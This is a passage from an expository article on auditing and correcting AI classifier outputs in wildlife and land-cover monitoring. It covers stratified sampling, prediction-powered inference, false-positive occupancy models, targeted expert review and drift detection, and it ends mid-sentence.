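People who map land from satellites have the same problem on a larger scale. They use a classifier to assign every pixel a class, such as forest or cleared land. In November 2025, an international committee of space agencies endorsed a protocol by Tyukavina and colleagues for checking these maps. Under this protocol, mappers estimate the deforested area from a reference sample rather than by counting the pixels the classifier labelled as deforested. The reference sample is a random set of places that people label by a more accurate method, often by studying several images of the same spot. The protocol also recommends that projects reserve at least 30% of their budget for checking accuracy.

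The map is still useful for defining the piles, which statisticians call strata. A poor map makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, since the answer comes entirely from the human labels. The same is true of the bird classifier in the example above.

Olofsson and colleagues use a hypothetical map of ten million pixels, of which 200,000 are labelled as deforestation. Analysts check 640 random pixels. In the deforestation class, 66 of 75 really are deforested. They also find one deforested pixel among 165 labelled "stable forest" and two among 325 labelled "stable non-forest". Because these three misses come from much larger classes, they add about 59,000 pixels to the estimate of deforestation, bringing it to about 235,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 167,000 to 304,000. They also account for about 95% of the estimate's variance. The map's own count of 200,000 lies inside the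 interval, so this sample doesn't prove the count wrong, but a pixel count alone has no interval.

Such misses can cost a country money if it is paid for reducing deforestation. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates*, point out that a few missed pixels in a large stable class can make the interval too wide to show that deforestation fell. They propose splitting the large class so that most of the misses fall into a smaller one. Mappers often do this with a buffer, a strip of pixels around the edge of the mapped change, where misses tend to concentrate.

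Tyukavina and colleagues describe an example from Nepal in which analysts divided the country into six strata, including a one-pixel buffer, and checked 100 random units in each. They estimated forest loss at 2.9% of the country, with a standard error about a fifth of that estimate. Their figures imply that just under half of the loss was in the stratum mapped as loss. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of the estimate, the analysts needed another 879 labels, including 471 from stable non-forest, where the first 100 checks had found only one case of loss. In the core of the stable forest, 100 checks had found no loss. The planning formula would have allocated no samples to that stratum if they had entered its loss as zero, so they entered 0.01% instead.

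### Sampling across score bands

Ecologists can split the unflagged pile in a similar way by classifier score, because a window that scored just under the threshold is more likely to contain the bird than one that scored near zero. *All thresholds barred* (Navine et al., 2024) drops the threshold altogether and estimates call density, the share of all windows that contain the species' call. Call density is the base rate *π* applied to audio.

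Their method sorts all the windows by score and cuts them into bands. With four bands, the lowest-scoring half of the windows forms the first, the next quarter forms the second, and the top two hold an eighth each. An expert labels the same number of random windows from every band, usually 50, which puts more effort per window into the high scores, where the calls should be. If *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>4</sub> are the shares of sampled windows that contain the call, then

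call density = 0.5 *s*<sub>1</sub> + 0.25 *s*<sub>2</sub> + 0.125 *s*<sub>3</sub> + 0.125 *s*<sub>4</sub>

This is the stratified estimator with bands in place of piles. To estimate the uncertainty, the team models each band's true share with a Beta distribution, a probability curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are the number of sampled windows with the call and the number without it, each plus 0.1. The team draws a value for each of the four bands, combines the values into a density, and repeats this many times. The interval is the middle 90% of the resulting densities. The counts exclude windows that the expert can't decide on, which widens the interval.

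The added 0.1 keeps a band with no calls from having zero uncertainty, but it is optimistic. For a band with no calls in 50 windows, the upper end of the 90% interval is only about 1%, while the rule of three gives 6%. That difference is large in the lowest band, which holds half of all the windows. Navine and colleagues chose 0.1 because it worked in simulated audits on synthetic data and on 6.4 hours of fully annotated dawn chorus from Pennsylvania, covering 48 species. The intervals contained the true density about as often as they should, even for species that the classifier handled badly. On the synthetic data, using more than four to six bands brought no further improvement, but more labels per band kept reducing the error.

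They then applied the method to 17.5 hours of recordings from five sites on the island of Hawai‘i. For the ‘amakihi, a common honeycreeper, the density was 0.333 when estimated from 200 labels and 0.380 when calculated from full annotation. For the ‘ua‘u, an endangered petrel that calls in less than 1% of windows, the team used 800 labels, and both figures were 0.009. The interval contained the annotated value for both birds, but not for the ‘ōma‘o, a thrush with an estimated density of 0.200 and an annotated density of 0.155. The annotators had originally marked the recordings for other purposes, so some of the disagreement may come from calls that straddled two windows.

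### Why one threshold misleads between sites

Ecologists often care less about the total than about whether a bird is more active at one site than another. Many count detections above a single threshold and compare the counts, which seems fair because every site gets the same treatment. But with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of windows that the classifier flags is

flag rate = *rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)

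Suppose *r* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.02. A site where the bird calls in 10% of windows has a flag rate of 9.8%, and one where it calls in 2% has a flag rate of 3.6%. False positives reduce a fivefold difference in calling to a less than threefold difference in flag rate. *r* and *f* can also vary between sites. If the birds call in 10% of windows at two sites but a noisy stream halves recall at one of them, the flag rate there falls from 9.8% to 5.8%, and a reader would think that the site had lost about 40% of its birdsong.

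Navine and colleagues found such a shift in their own data. A threshold at the bottom of the top band would have caught an estimated 38% of the windows with ‘amakihi across the whole study, but 50% at Pu‘u Lā‘au, a dry forest with little competing sound. The bird really was most active at that site, but counting detections would have exaggerated its activity there.

The surest fix is to draw a separate audit sample at each site, which multiplies the expert's work by the number of sites. The team also tried shortcuts that reuse the study-wide labels. One assumes that a window in a given band is equally likely to contain the bird at every site. Another assumes that windows with the bird have the same spread of scores at every site, and that windows without it do too. The team then finds the mixture of these two spreads that best matches the site's scores. A third takes the geometric mean of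 the two results. The table shows the call densities for the ‘amakihi as rounded percentages of windows.

| Site | Full annotation | Audit at the site | Same chance in each band | Same spread of scores | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hakalau | 24% | 18% | 20% | 4% | 9% |
| Pu‘u Lā‘au | 75% | 77% | 64% | 99% | 80% |
| Hāmākua | 0% | – | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Mauna Kea | 0% | – | 26% | 0% | 0% |
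| Mauna Loa | 0% | – | 21% | 0% | 0% |

Estimates based on the same-chance assumption were reasonably accurate at the two sites with ‘amakihi, but they also put the bird in 12–26% of windows at three sites where it doesn't occur. The same-spread assumption gave accurate estimates for the empty sites but turned a threefold difference between the occupied ones into a 25-fold difference. For the petrel on Mauna Kea, it gave a density of 0.97 where annotators had found 0.19, because strong wind had pushed 97.5% of that site's windows into the top band, with or without petrels. Combining the two results helped in several cases, though not at Hakalau. A study-wide audit can therefore correct the study-wide total but still give misleading estimates for individual sites.

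### Prediction-powered inference

The methods so far all use the AI's output to sort records into groups. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a more general form that works directly with the predictions, which can be flags, probabilities or measurements. Let *ŷ* be the AI's prediction for a record and *y* the expert's label. There are *N* records with predictions only, and *n* randomly chosen ones that also have expert labels. The estimate of the average of *y* is

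(mean of *ŷ* over the *N* records) − (mean of *ŷ* − *y* over the *n* labelled records)

The first part is what the AI alone would report. The second part, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the AI's average error as the experts measured it. Subtracting it removes the bias, whatever kind of model made the predictions. The 95% interval extends either side of the estimate by

1.96 √( *s*<sup>2</sup><sub>*ŷ*−*y*</sub> / *n* + *s*<sup>2</sup><sub>*ŷ*</sub> / *N* )

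where *s*<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the quantity in its subscript. Since *N* is usually huge, the width depends mainly on how much the AI's errors vary. Without the AI, the width would depend on how much the labels themselves vary.

In the bird example, suppose the expert had labelled 700 windows drawn at random from all 100,000, with no split into piles. The AI flags 2% of the windows, and its average error is −0.58 percentage points because it misses more windows than it wrongly flags. Subtracting that error gives a corrected estimate of 2.58%, the same as before. The standard error is about 446 windows, close to the 440 from the stratified audit. With the 700 labels alone, the standard error would be about 600 windows, and the analyst would need some 1,260 labels to reduce it to 446.

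Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on datasets for which they already had the correct labels, hiding most of them in each of 100 trials. One dataset covered 1,596 parcels of land in the Amazon, labeled largely through field visits. The method needed 21 labels to show that any deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 for the classical approach. It needed 189 labels instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. The gain was smaller in a study of gene expression, where it needed 764 labels instead of 900. In every application, an interval based on the AI's predictions alone missed the true value. *Revisiting inference after prediction (2023)* compared the method with an earlier way of correcting for prediction errors. Of the two methods, only the prediction-powered one produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should in the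 paper's simulations.

The idea is older than machine learning. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that their formula for an average is the difference estimator from survey sampling, and land-cover mappers use similar estimators. Tyukavina and colleagues report that, in one case, combining a coarse map with a sample of finer images cut the standard error for tree-cover loss in Peru from 9.1% to 5.1%.

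A classifier can also make the interval wider if its errors vary more than the labels do, which easily happens when the target is rare. The wild cat appears in 0.1% of images, and its classifier is wrong on 1% of all images. Using its flags in the formula above would give an interval about three times as wide as ignoring them. *PPI++ (2023)* fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a weight *λ*, chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves the predictions out. For the cat, the best weight is about 0.08, so the predictions would barely affect the estimate.

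Prediction-powered inference also covers medians and regression coefficients, which matters for ecologists because errors that barely change an average can still distort a relationship. To estimate how calling changes with elevation, for example, an analyst regresses the AI's labels on elevation across all records, regresses the AI's errors on elevation in the audited records, and subtracts the second slope from the first. If the classifier misses more birds on windy ridges, the second slope reflects that.

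This works only if the audited records represent the rest. The standard version assumes that the labelled and unlabelled records come from the same population and that the AI was not trained on the labelled ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some kinds of mismatch between the two sets, but using old labels from another forest because they are convenient would generally give a biased correction with a misleadingly narrow interval. An audit from last spring has the same weakness if the recorders, birds or background noise have changed since, so a monitoring programme has to repeat its audits.

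## Modelling classifier error and choosing what experts review

An audit can correct a count or an average, but an occupancy estimate also depends on which sites have the false alarms. The basic occupancy model treats a single false alarm as proof that the species is present. Ecologists can instead include false alarms in the model, then ask experts to review the records that would most improve its estimates. Experts then have much less to listen to, but the method relies on assumptions about the classifier that ecologists can't fully test with the chosen records.

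### Adding a false-alarm rate

Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, added one parameter to the basic model. Let *p*<sub>11</sub> be the probability of a detection on one occasion at an occupied site, and *p*<sub>10</sub> the probability of a detection at an empty one. The probability of a particular record with *y* detections in *K* occasions is then

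*ψ* *p*<sub>11</sub><sup>*y*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>11</sub>)<sup>*K*−*y*</sup> + (1 − *ψ*) *p*<sub>10</sub><sup>*y*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>10</sub>)<sup>*K*−*y*</sup>

The basic model is the special case in which *p*<sub>10</sub> is zero.

The earlier site had the record 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, with *ψ* at 0.3 and a detection probability of 0.4. The basic model gave a 100% probability that the site was occupied. If the false-alarm rate *p*<sub>10</sub> is 0.05, the probability is 35%, and a second detection would raise it to 87%. If *p*<sub>10</sub> is 0.01, the single detection gives 70%. The result therefore depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, and the analyst needs a source for it.

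Small false-alarm rates also add up over repeated visits. At 5%, an empty site has a 23% chance of at least one detection in five visits. Royle and Link simulated a species that lived at 60% of sites and found that a 5% rate raised the basic model's average estimate to 69–72%. A 10% rate raised it to 76–82%. Their own model gave averages of 56–60%, but its estimates varied widely when data were sparse. With 100 sites, a 40% detection probability and a 10% false-alarm rate, the standard deviation was 21 percentage points.

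### Two explanations for the same data

Royle and Link also fitted both models to a bird survey in which observers visited 50 roadside stops 11 times. Once the model allowed for false alarms, estimated occupancy fell from 72% to 36% for the common yellowthroat, a small warbler, and from 84% to 43% for the ovenbird. For both species, the new model fitted the data much better.

The better fit shows that the stops differ, but not why. In the fitted model, observers recorded yellowthroats on 59% of visits at about a third of the stops and on 10% of visits at the rest. Royle and Link's model treats the second group as empty stops with false alarms. A model in which yellowthroats lived at every stop but were scarce or quiet at most of them would fit the data exactly as well. More visits of the same kind would not show whether the bird is common and often hard to detect or rarer and often misreported.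 *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, Nichols and colleagues, 2011) lists this confusion among the reasons ecologists had struggled to use Royle and Link's model.

The equations have a second ambiguity that is easier to remove. Suppose a species occupies 80% of sites, with a 70% detection rate there and a 40% false-alarm rate elsewhere. The data would look the same if it occupied 20% of sites, with a 40% detection rate and a 70% false-alarm rate. Royle and Link rule out the second version by assuming that detections are more likely where the species is present. This is sensible for most classifiers, but it doesn't help with the yellowthroats.

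### What verified records and outside knowledge add

Miller and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by separating certain detections from uncertain ones. In their model, *b* is the share of certain detections among all detections at occupied sites.

| | No detection | Uncertain detection | Certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty site | 1 − *p*<sub>10</sub> | *p*<sub>10</sub> | 0 |
| Occupied site | 1 − *p*<sub>11</sub> | (1 − *b*) *p*<sub>11</sub> | *b* *p*<sub>11</sub> |

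The zero in the top row supplies the missing information, because it means a quiet yellowthroat stop can't be empty if experts confirm any of its detections. If they check many detections at these stops and confirm none, false alarms become the better explanation.

Researchers played recorded frog calls in an experiment, so they knew the true occupancy. The basic model overestimated it by nearly 80%, while the new model was highly accurate once a small portion of the true detections counted as certain. Miller and colleagues then applied the new model to three frog species at 124 sites in and around a canal park in Maryland. They treated faint calling as uncertain and louder choruses as certain, and added records of animals that surveyors had identified in the hand at 34 randomly chosen wetlands. The estimated false-alarm rates were 3% or lower, yet allowing for them cut the pickerel frog's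 estimated occupancy by more than half. The evidence for that correction was weak, because the models with and without false alarms fitted the pickerel data almost equally well.

When a team checks only some sites, the method also assumes that error rates are similar at the others. The Hawaiian bird recordings showed that this assumption can be wrong.

A team with no verified records can use earlier tests of its classifier to set a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst knows before seeing the new data. Monchy, Etienne and Gimenez (2025), in *Using informative priors to account for identifiability issues in occupancy models*, separate the camera's chance of capturing an animal from the classifier's chance of recognising it (its recall). In data simulated to resemble a lynx survey in France, a 90% capture rate with 66% recall fitted exactly as well as a 50%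 capture rate with 93% recall. A prior concentrated around the true recall of 90% cut the average error in the estimated capture rate from 13 percentage points to 2.

Occupancy was about 74% in both of those fits, so Monchy and colleagues advise that researchers who care only about occupancy don't need the informative prior. The prior matters more to a team deciding whether to buy better cameras or retrain the classifier. A prior on the false-alarm rate could also help with the yellowthroats. If tests had shown that observers misreport the bird on 1% of visits, most of the detections at the quiet stops would have to be real. But a prior can mislead if the test behind it is unrepresentative. The simulated prior was centred on the true value, whereas real recall can collapse in a new area, as it did for the chamois in Ain.

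### Using each detection's score

All of these models treat a detection as a yes or a no, which discards the difference between a score that barely passes the threshold and one near the maximum. In *Towards Automated Animal Density Estimation with Acoustic Spatial Capture-Recapture*, Wang, Ye and Borchers (2023) kept the scores in a simulated survey of Hainan gibbons. They estimated the number of calls per hectare per hour from which microphones picked up each call. The microphone array was simulated, but the classifier's scores and false-alarm rates came from real gibbon recordings.

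With no false alarms in the data, the standard method was within 1% of the true figure on average. When false alarms were present but ignored, its estimates were 17% too high, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true figure only 72–78% of the time. The most accurate of three corrected models treated each score as a draw from one of two distributions, one for gibbons and one for other sounds. It reduced the bias to about 3%, and its intervals contained the true figure about 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues generated the data under much the same assumptions as the model's, including that false alarms come from quieter sources, so a real survey would be a harder test.

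### Rare bats need more checking

Verification takes expert time, and some species need more of it than others. In *Coupling validation effort with in situ bioacoustic data improves estimating relative activity*, Stratton, Irvine and colleagues (2022) studied this with bat recordings from 55 sites in British Columbia. Their model estimates how often the classification software mistakes each species for each of the others. A bat expert had reviewed every recording that the software assigned to a species, so the researchers could hide some of the expert's labels and test how well the model performed without them.

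They tried nine levels of effort, three times each. Sixteen of the 27 fits failed to settle on stable estimates, mainly because random selection had produced too few verified recordings of the least active species. In each failed fit, those species had fewer than 800 verified recordings, out of many thousands in total. When a fit succeeded, further checking changed the results little.

Spreading expert review across sites may also help. All three fits failed when the expert's labels covered three-quarters of the visits at half of the sites, an average of 28,829 recordings. Two of three succeeded when the labels covered a quarter of the visits at every site, only 19,520 recordings.

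Stratton and colleagues suggest giving each species a quota and filling it with randomly chosen recordings, so that experts don't spend most of their time confirming the most common bat. They had not yet tested this. A team would have to set the quotas by the software's labels, since nobody knows the true species before review. Recordings the software left unlabelled would need their own quota, or experts would miss the bats in them.

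The study also supports checking records from the survey itself. In simulations, this produced intervals for bat activity that were on average 18% narrower than those from a separate set of reference recordings and 36% narrower than those from priors alone. For occupancy, the three approaches performed about equally, probably because the software was right more than 80% of the time for every species.

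### How ACORN chooses records

A fixed quota does not change with what the expert finds. ACORN (Active Continuous-Score Occupancy Modeling) updates the choice of what to review after every batch. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which is designed for surveys in which each occasion is one sound recording or one day of camera images. An occasion's score is the highest score the classifier gave the species during that recording or day.

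The first step fits two bell curves to the scores, one for occasions with the species and one for occasions without it. Unreviewed scores help to determine the overall shape, while each reviewed score goes to the curve that matches the expert's label. The ratio *L* of the two curves' heights at a given score measures how strongly that score favours the species. At an occupied site, the odds that the occasion contains the species are

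*L* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.4 and *L* is 20, the probability is 93%. Each unreviewed occasion also multiplies the odds of occupancy by (1 − *p*) + *pL*. With the same *p*, a site where *ψ* is 0.3, one occasion has an *L* of 20 and the other four have an *L* of 0.1 has a 38% probability of being occupied, so a high score raises the probability of occupancy but doesn't establish it.

ACORN fits the curves separately from the ecological model, while an earlier method, which Rhinehart and colleagues published in 2022, fits them together. Joint fitting is efficient if the curves have the right shape, because information about sites and scores can reinforce each other. If the shape is wrong, the ecological model can distort the curves to account for higher scores at some sites, and the distorted curves then change the occupancy estimates. ACORN avoids this by passing information only from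 the curves to the ecological model. Separate fitting helped most for the quarter of bird species whose scores departed furthest from the assumed pattern.

The next step ranks the unreviewed occasions by expected information gain, the amount by which an expert's answer should reduce uncertainty. If *q* is the probability of a yes, then

gain = uncertainty now − [*q* × uncertainty after a yes + (1 − *q*) × uncertainty after a no]

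Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. At the example site, the uncertainty about whether the species is present is 0.96 bits. If the expert reviews the high-scoring occasion, there is a 36% chance of a yes, which would establish that the site is occupied. There is a 64% chance of a no, which would lower the probability of occupancy to 4% and leave 0.25 bits. The expected gain is 0.96 − 0.64 × 0.25, or 0.80 bits. Reviewing one of the low-scoring occasions would gain only 0.03 bits.

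Once the expert has confirmed the species at a site, another recording from that site would add nothing about occupancy there, even if its score were even higher. Yet the common practice of reviewing the highest scores first would put that recording at the front of the queue. A second detection at a confirmed site can still have some value because ACORN's full calculation covers occupancy at all sites and how environmental conditions affect occupancy and detection.

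### What the targeting saves

Haucke and colleagues tested ACORN on data that people had already labelled, revealing labels only when the method selected them for review. They used the 50 most common bird species in one set of recordings and the 25 most common species in a camera-trap dataset. The benchmark was a basic occupancy model fitted to all the labels. They counted the reviews that the median species needed to meet each of four standards, which covered the occupancy estimates, the ranking of sites, and the conclusions about what affects occupancy and detection. The table gives the figure for whichever standard required the most reviews.

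| Choice of records | Birds, labels only | Birds, labels and scores | Camera traps, labels only | Camera traps, labels and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 535 | 405 | 825 | 300 |
| Highest score | 685 | 175 | 850 | 125 |
| Most information about the whole model | 405 | 95 | 400 | 75 |
| Most information about the ecological results | 565 | 75 | 375 | 50 |

ACORN combines the bottom row with labels and scores. It needed 75 reviews per bird species, compared with 175 for the highest-score policy. At ten minutes a recording, 75 reviews take 12.5 expert-hours, while reviewing all 1,302 recordings would take 217. For camera traps, expert time fell from about 125 hours to 3.5.

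Much of the saving comes from using the scores in the model. An expert who reviewed the highest-scoring bird recordings would need 685 reviews if the model ignored the scores and 175 if it used them. Choosing what to review by information gain reduces the number further, but targeting the ecological results in particular saves only 20 more bird reviews than targeting the whole model.

The 12.5 hours also cover only one species. Reviewing 50 species separately would take 625 hours, almost three times the 217 hours needed to play every recording once. An expert who noted every bird in a single pass would need more than 217 hours, since identifying 50 species is slower than listening for one, but the advantage over full review would still shrink considerably. Haucke and colleagues leave the question of how to divide effort among several species to future work, and they excluded the rarest species,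 which are hard to model even with complete labels.

### Where targeted review can mislead

If an expert rejects 40 of the 75 recordings that ACORN selects, it doesn't follow that the classifier is wrong 53% of the time, because ACORN favours recordings that could change the results. ACORN takes only the top-ranked recordings in each round, so low-ranked ones have no chance of selection and sampling weights can't correct the figure. Haucke and colleagues describe their labels as intentionally non-representative and don't use them to certify the classifier.

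*A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates from machine learning outputs* (Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of records to verify can change an occupancy estimate. The researchers studied howler monkeys at 58 sites in Belize, where extensive listening put occupancy at about 0.55. One version of Miller's model gave an estimate of 0.97 when the verified clips were the highest-scoring ones, and 0.16 when they were chosen at random. Katsis and colleagues explain that high-scoring clips can bias the estimated false-alarm rate if the detection part of the model is fitted to them. The test was harsh because the detection threshold was only 0.01. When the threshold was 0.77, the same model with high-scoring clips gave an estimate of 0.68.

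In the same study, reviewing random clips was a poor way to find monkeys. Checking ten random clips per site confirmed monkeys at five sites, while checking ten high-scoring clips confirmed them at 21. A basic model estimated occupancy at 0.26 from the random clips and 0.57 from the high-scoring clips. The high-scoring clips usually contained monkeys because the classifier was good and the monkeys are loud. False alarms were not a problem because a person had checked every detection.

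Choosing records by score doesn't bias a model whose score curves are correct, because the model accounts for the scores. Bias arises when the curves are wrong, as Haucke and colleagues found they were for many species. Occasions without a detection tended to score higher at occupied sites than at sites that were probably empty. For impala, the averages were 6.7 and 5.0 on the classifier's raw scale. Some of these occasions contained animals that the original annotators had missed. The classifier may also have learned to associate certain backgrounds with the species. The researchers tried several more flexible models, but none worked reliably across species and review budgets.

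Wrong curves can also keep the expert from hearing the evidence that would correct them. If the birds in one valley sing a local dialect that the classifier scores very low, ACORN would treat those scores as strong evidence that the birds are absent. It would then calculate almost no expected gain from reviewing the recordings and rank them near the bottom, so the expert might never hear them. One of the three stopping rules that Haucke and colleagues tested ends the review once the expected gain is small, but it wouldn't help here because it relies on the same curves.

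### Keeping part of the budget random

A team can guard against this by reserving some expert time for records drawn at random from the full list, including those already reviewed. Drawing only from unreviewed records would leave out many of the likely detections. Katsis and colleagues suggest sampling at random within score bands, as in the call-density audits. If the inclusion probabilities are known, the team can use these labels to estimate precision and recall, which it can't do with targeted labels.

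The random labels can also test the score curves if the team writes down the model's predictions before fitting it to those labels. Suppose the curves predict birds in two of 100 random low-scoring recordings, and the expert hears birds in eight. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand tries. The team would then have good reason to distrust the low end of the curves and check where the eight recordings came from.

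One random sample can serve every species if the expert notes all the species in each recording. In a survey like the one with 50 bird species, playing 300 random recordings would take about 50 hours, or one hour per species. The sample would still be a weak check for rare birds. If the expert found no misses for a species, the rule of three would allow for misses in up to 1% of recordings, or 13 of the 1,302, and the rarest of the 50 species appeared in only 20 recordings.

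The team can also give uncertain records a higher chance of selection, as long as every record has some chance. The expert then spends more time on informative records, and the team can still calculate weights. Haucke and colleagues point to work that extends prediction-powered inference in this direction. They compared random and targeted review only as alternatives, so their results don't show how best to divide a budget between the two.

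## Detecting when a classifier's errors change over time

An expert audit measures a classifier's errors only for the period it covers. Its results can become outdated because of drift, which is a change in the incoming data or in the relation between the data and the correct labels. A programme that runs for years needs a way to detect drift without having experts relabel everything each season.

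### What can change

Write *X* for a record, such as a photograph or a few seconds of sound, and *Y* for its correct label. The probability of a particular record with a particular label is

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*)

P(*X*) is the distribution of incoming records. It changes when snow covers the ground or a stream gets louder, even if the same animals pass the same sensor.

P(*Y*) is the frequency of each species among the records. It changes when wildebeest migrate or a disease kills most of the rabbits.

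P(*Y* | *X*) is the probability of each label for a given record. It changed for photographs of African elephants when taxonomists split the species in two, because the same photograph then had a different correct label. It can also change unnoticed when one species replaces another that looks or sounds the same.

These changes often happen together. A migration, for example, changes both P(*X*) and P(*Y*) because the cameras photograph different animals. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in P(*X*) alone "virtual drift" and a change in P(*Y* | *X*) alone "real drift". Virtual drift can still do harm, because a classifier that performs poorly on snowy pictures makes more mistakes when more of its pictures contain snow.

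Rastikerdar and Guan (2024), in *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models*, measured the combined effect at three Serengeti cameras. They trained a small classifier on images from 154 other cameras and from the start of each test camera's record. Between the first third of the record and the last third, accuracy fell from 81% to 52% at one camera, 68% to 59% at another and 88% to 64% at the third. Seasonal changes in the background probably explain part of the fall, but the mix of species may also have changed.

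Classifiers of sound recordings have the same problem. In tests on underwater recordings, *Do bioacoustic foundation models hear through the noise?* (2026) found that noise conditions explained more of the variation in detection performance than the choice of model did. Models did best when the training and test recordings had similar noise. A long-running programme can rarely arrange that, because nobody knows what noise its future recordings will contain.

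A change in P(*Y*) alters precision even if the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, as in the example of the valley with fewer badgers. But species frequencies are also what ecologists set out to measure, so an alarm may be triggered only by a real change in the animal population, such as wildebeest leaving the area.

### Fewer animals or a worse classifier

Suppose a programme's detections of a bird fall by 40% over ten years. Leaving false positives aside, the expected number of detections in *N* recordings is

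detections = *N* × *r* × *π*

where *π* is the share of recordings made while the bird was calling nearby, and *r* is the chance that such a recording produces a detection. In this formula *r* has to cover the microphone's misses as well as the classifier's. The count depends only on the product of *r* and *π*. A 40% fall in calling would produce the trend, and so would a stable population if *r* slipped by 5% a year, because 0.95<sup>10</sup> is about 0.60.

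Unlike a simple count of calls, an occupancy model fitted separately for each year gives some protection against changes in a classifier's errors, because it estimates the detection probability from that year's repeated surveys.

Microphones lose sensitivity over time. *Revealing the ecological content of long-duration audio-recordings of the environment* reports that microphones deteriorated during 13 months of recording, most obviously after heavy rain. Each recorder had two microphones, so the researchers tried to detect failures automatically by comparing the left and right channels, but this worked only some of the time. They instead listened to recordings at regular intervals and discarded the damaged channels.

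It can be hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. In *Detection Range of Acoustic Monitoring Devices in an Open Grassland Ecosystem*, an older recorder detected some species less often than a newer one, possibly because its microphone had degraded. But the older recorder also stood in a field that probably had taller vegetation, and with only two recorders the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

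New equipment can create the opposite error. *Observer‐free experimental evaluation of habitat and distance effects* found that one generation of a popular recorder was on average 10 decibels less sensitive than its two successors. In open air with no absorption, a recorder that is 10 decibels more sensitive would pick up the same call from about three times as far away, and so cover about ten times the area. The practical difference was probably smaller, because the ranges of the three generations overlapped considerably. Even so, a programme that upgraded its recorders halfway through could report a false recovery.

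### StreamTrap

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a benchmark called StreamTrap. It contains images from 546 cameras, each with at least six months of data. The researchers divided each camera's record into intervals of about 30 days. They let a model learn from the labelled images up to a given interval, then tested it on the next one.

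They first tested BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on pictures of many kinds of organisms, without training it further on the cameras' own images ("zero-shot" use). Its accuracy, averaged over species and intervals, was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. These averages show how much accuracy differed between cameras but don't measure how much it changed over time at any one camera.

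These results also come from favourable conditions, because the researchers told the model which species to expect at each camera. At ten randomly chosen cameras, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8% when the model had to choose among all 1,096 classes in the benchmark. StreamTrap includes only images in which MegaDetector found an animal with confidence above 0.8, so it can't be used to measure whether MegaDetector's misses changed over time.

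An obvious response to poor accuracy is to retrain the model on the site's past images. Jeon and colleagues tried this at 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of zero-shot accuracy. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.8% |
| Simple retraining on past images | 53.2% |
| Improved retraining on past images | 82.2% |
| Improved retraining on images from all periods | 90.4% |

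Simple retraining made the model worse at all 20 cameras. At one of them, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. One reason is that the two most common species account for about 71% of the images at a typical camera, so a retrained model learns to favour them. The mix of species then changes. Jeon and colleagues measure this by adding up the changes in every species' share of the images from one interval to the next:

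shift = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> | *p*<sub>*c*</sub>(now) − *p*<sub>*c*</sub>(next) |

They then average the result over all intervals. Half of this average is the share of images that would have to change species to turn one month's mix into the next. This share was about 6% at one example camera and 39% at another.

Drift was only part of the problem. When the researchers applied simple retraining to images from all periods at once, which largely removes the effect of time, the model still did worse than the zero-shot version at 214 of the 546 cameras. The improved method updates only a small part of the model and corrects for the imbalance between species. The gap of about eight points between the last two rows better indicates how much drift hurts performance, although the model in the last row also had more images to learn from.

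Choosing when to retrain is also difficult. Jeon and colleagues tested two rules that need no new labels. One retrains when the model's confidence drops, and the other retrains when new images look unlike the old ones. Both chose correctly only 47–48% of the time on a test where random guessing would score 50%. Keeping the old model where retraining would have helped gave an accuracy of 65% instead of 90%, and retraining where it hurt gave 65% instead of 86%. *Continually Adapt or Not (CAN)?*, which uses data from 546 camera traps in the same 17 datasets, found that models may need less frequent updates over time.

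The researchers could measure all of this only because people had already labelled the images from every interval. A working programme receiving the same images would have experienced the same drift, but it could not have measured its accuracy from the classifier's output alone.

### Detecting drift without labels

Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, note that most published drift detectors need correct labels immediately, which is unrealistic. Label-free detectors instead look for changes in the records or in the output of models run on them.

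The most direct approach measures the distance between old and new inputs. One common measure, maximum mean discrepancy, starts with a similarity score *k* that is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. It then calculates

average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

If nothing has changed, old records resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. Rastikerdar and Guan's system uses a simpler method suited to cameras, comparing each new empty picture with an earlier one taken at a similar time of day.

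A large distance shows that the inputs have changed, but the change may be harmless. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant and none of the changes mattered in practice. When Rastikerdar and Guan's system detects a change, it therefore pastes cut-out animals from the training images onto current backgrounds and checks whether the classifier still recognises them. The labels of the pasted animals are known, so this gives an accuracy estimate without new human work. But it can't reveal errors on animals missing from the cut-outs.

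Other detectors watch the classifier's scores. The population stability index, which is common in finance, divides the scores into bands and compares the old share *p*<sub>*i*</sub> in each band with the new share *q*<sub>*i*</sub>:

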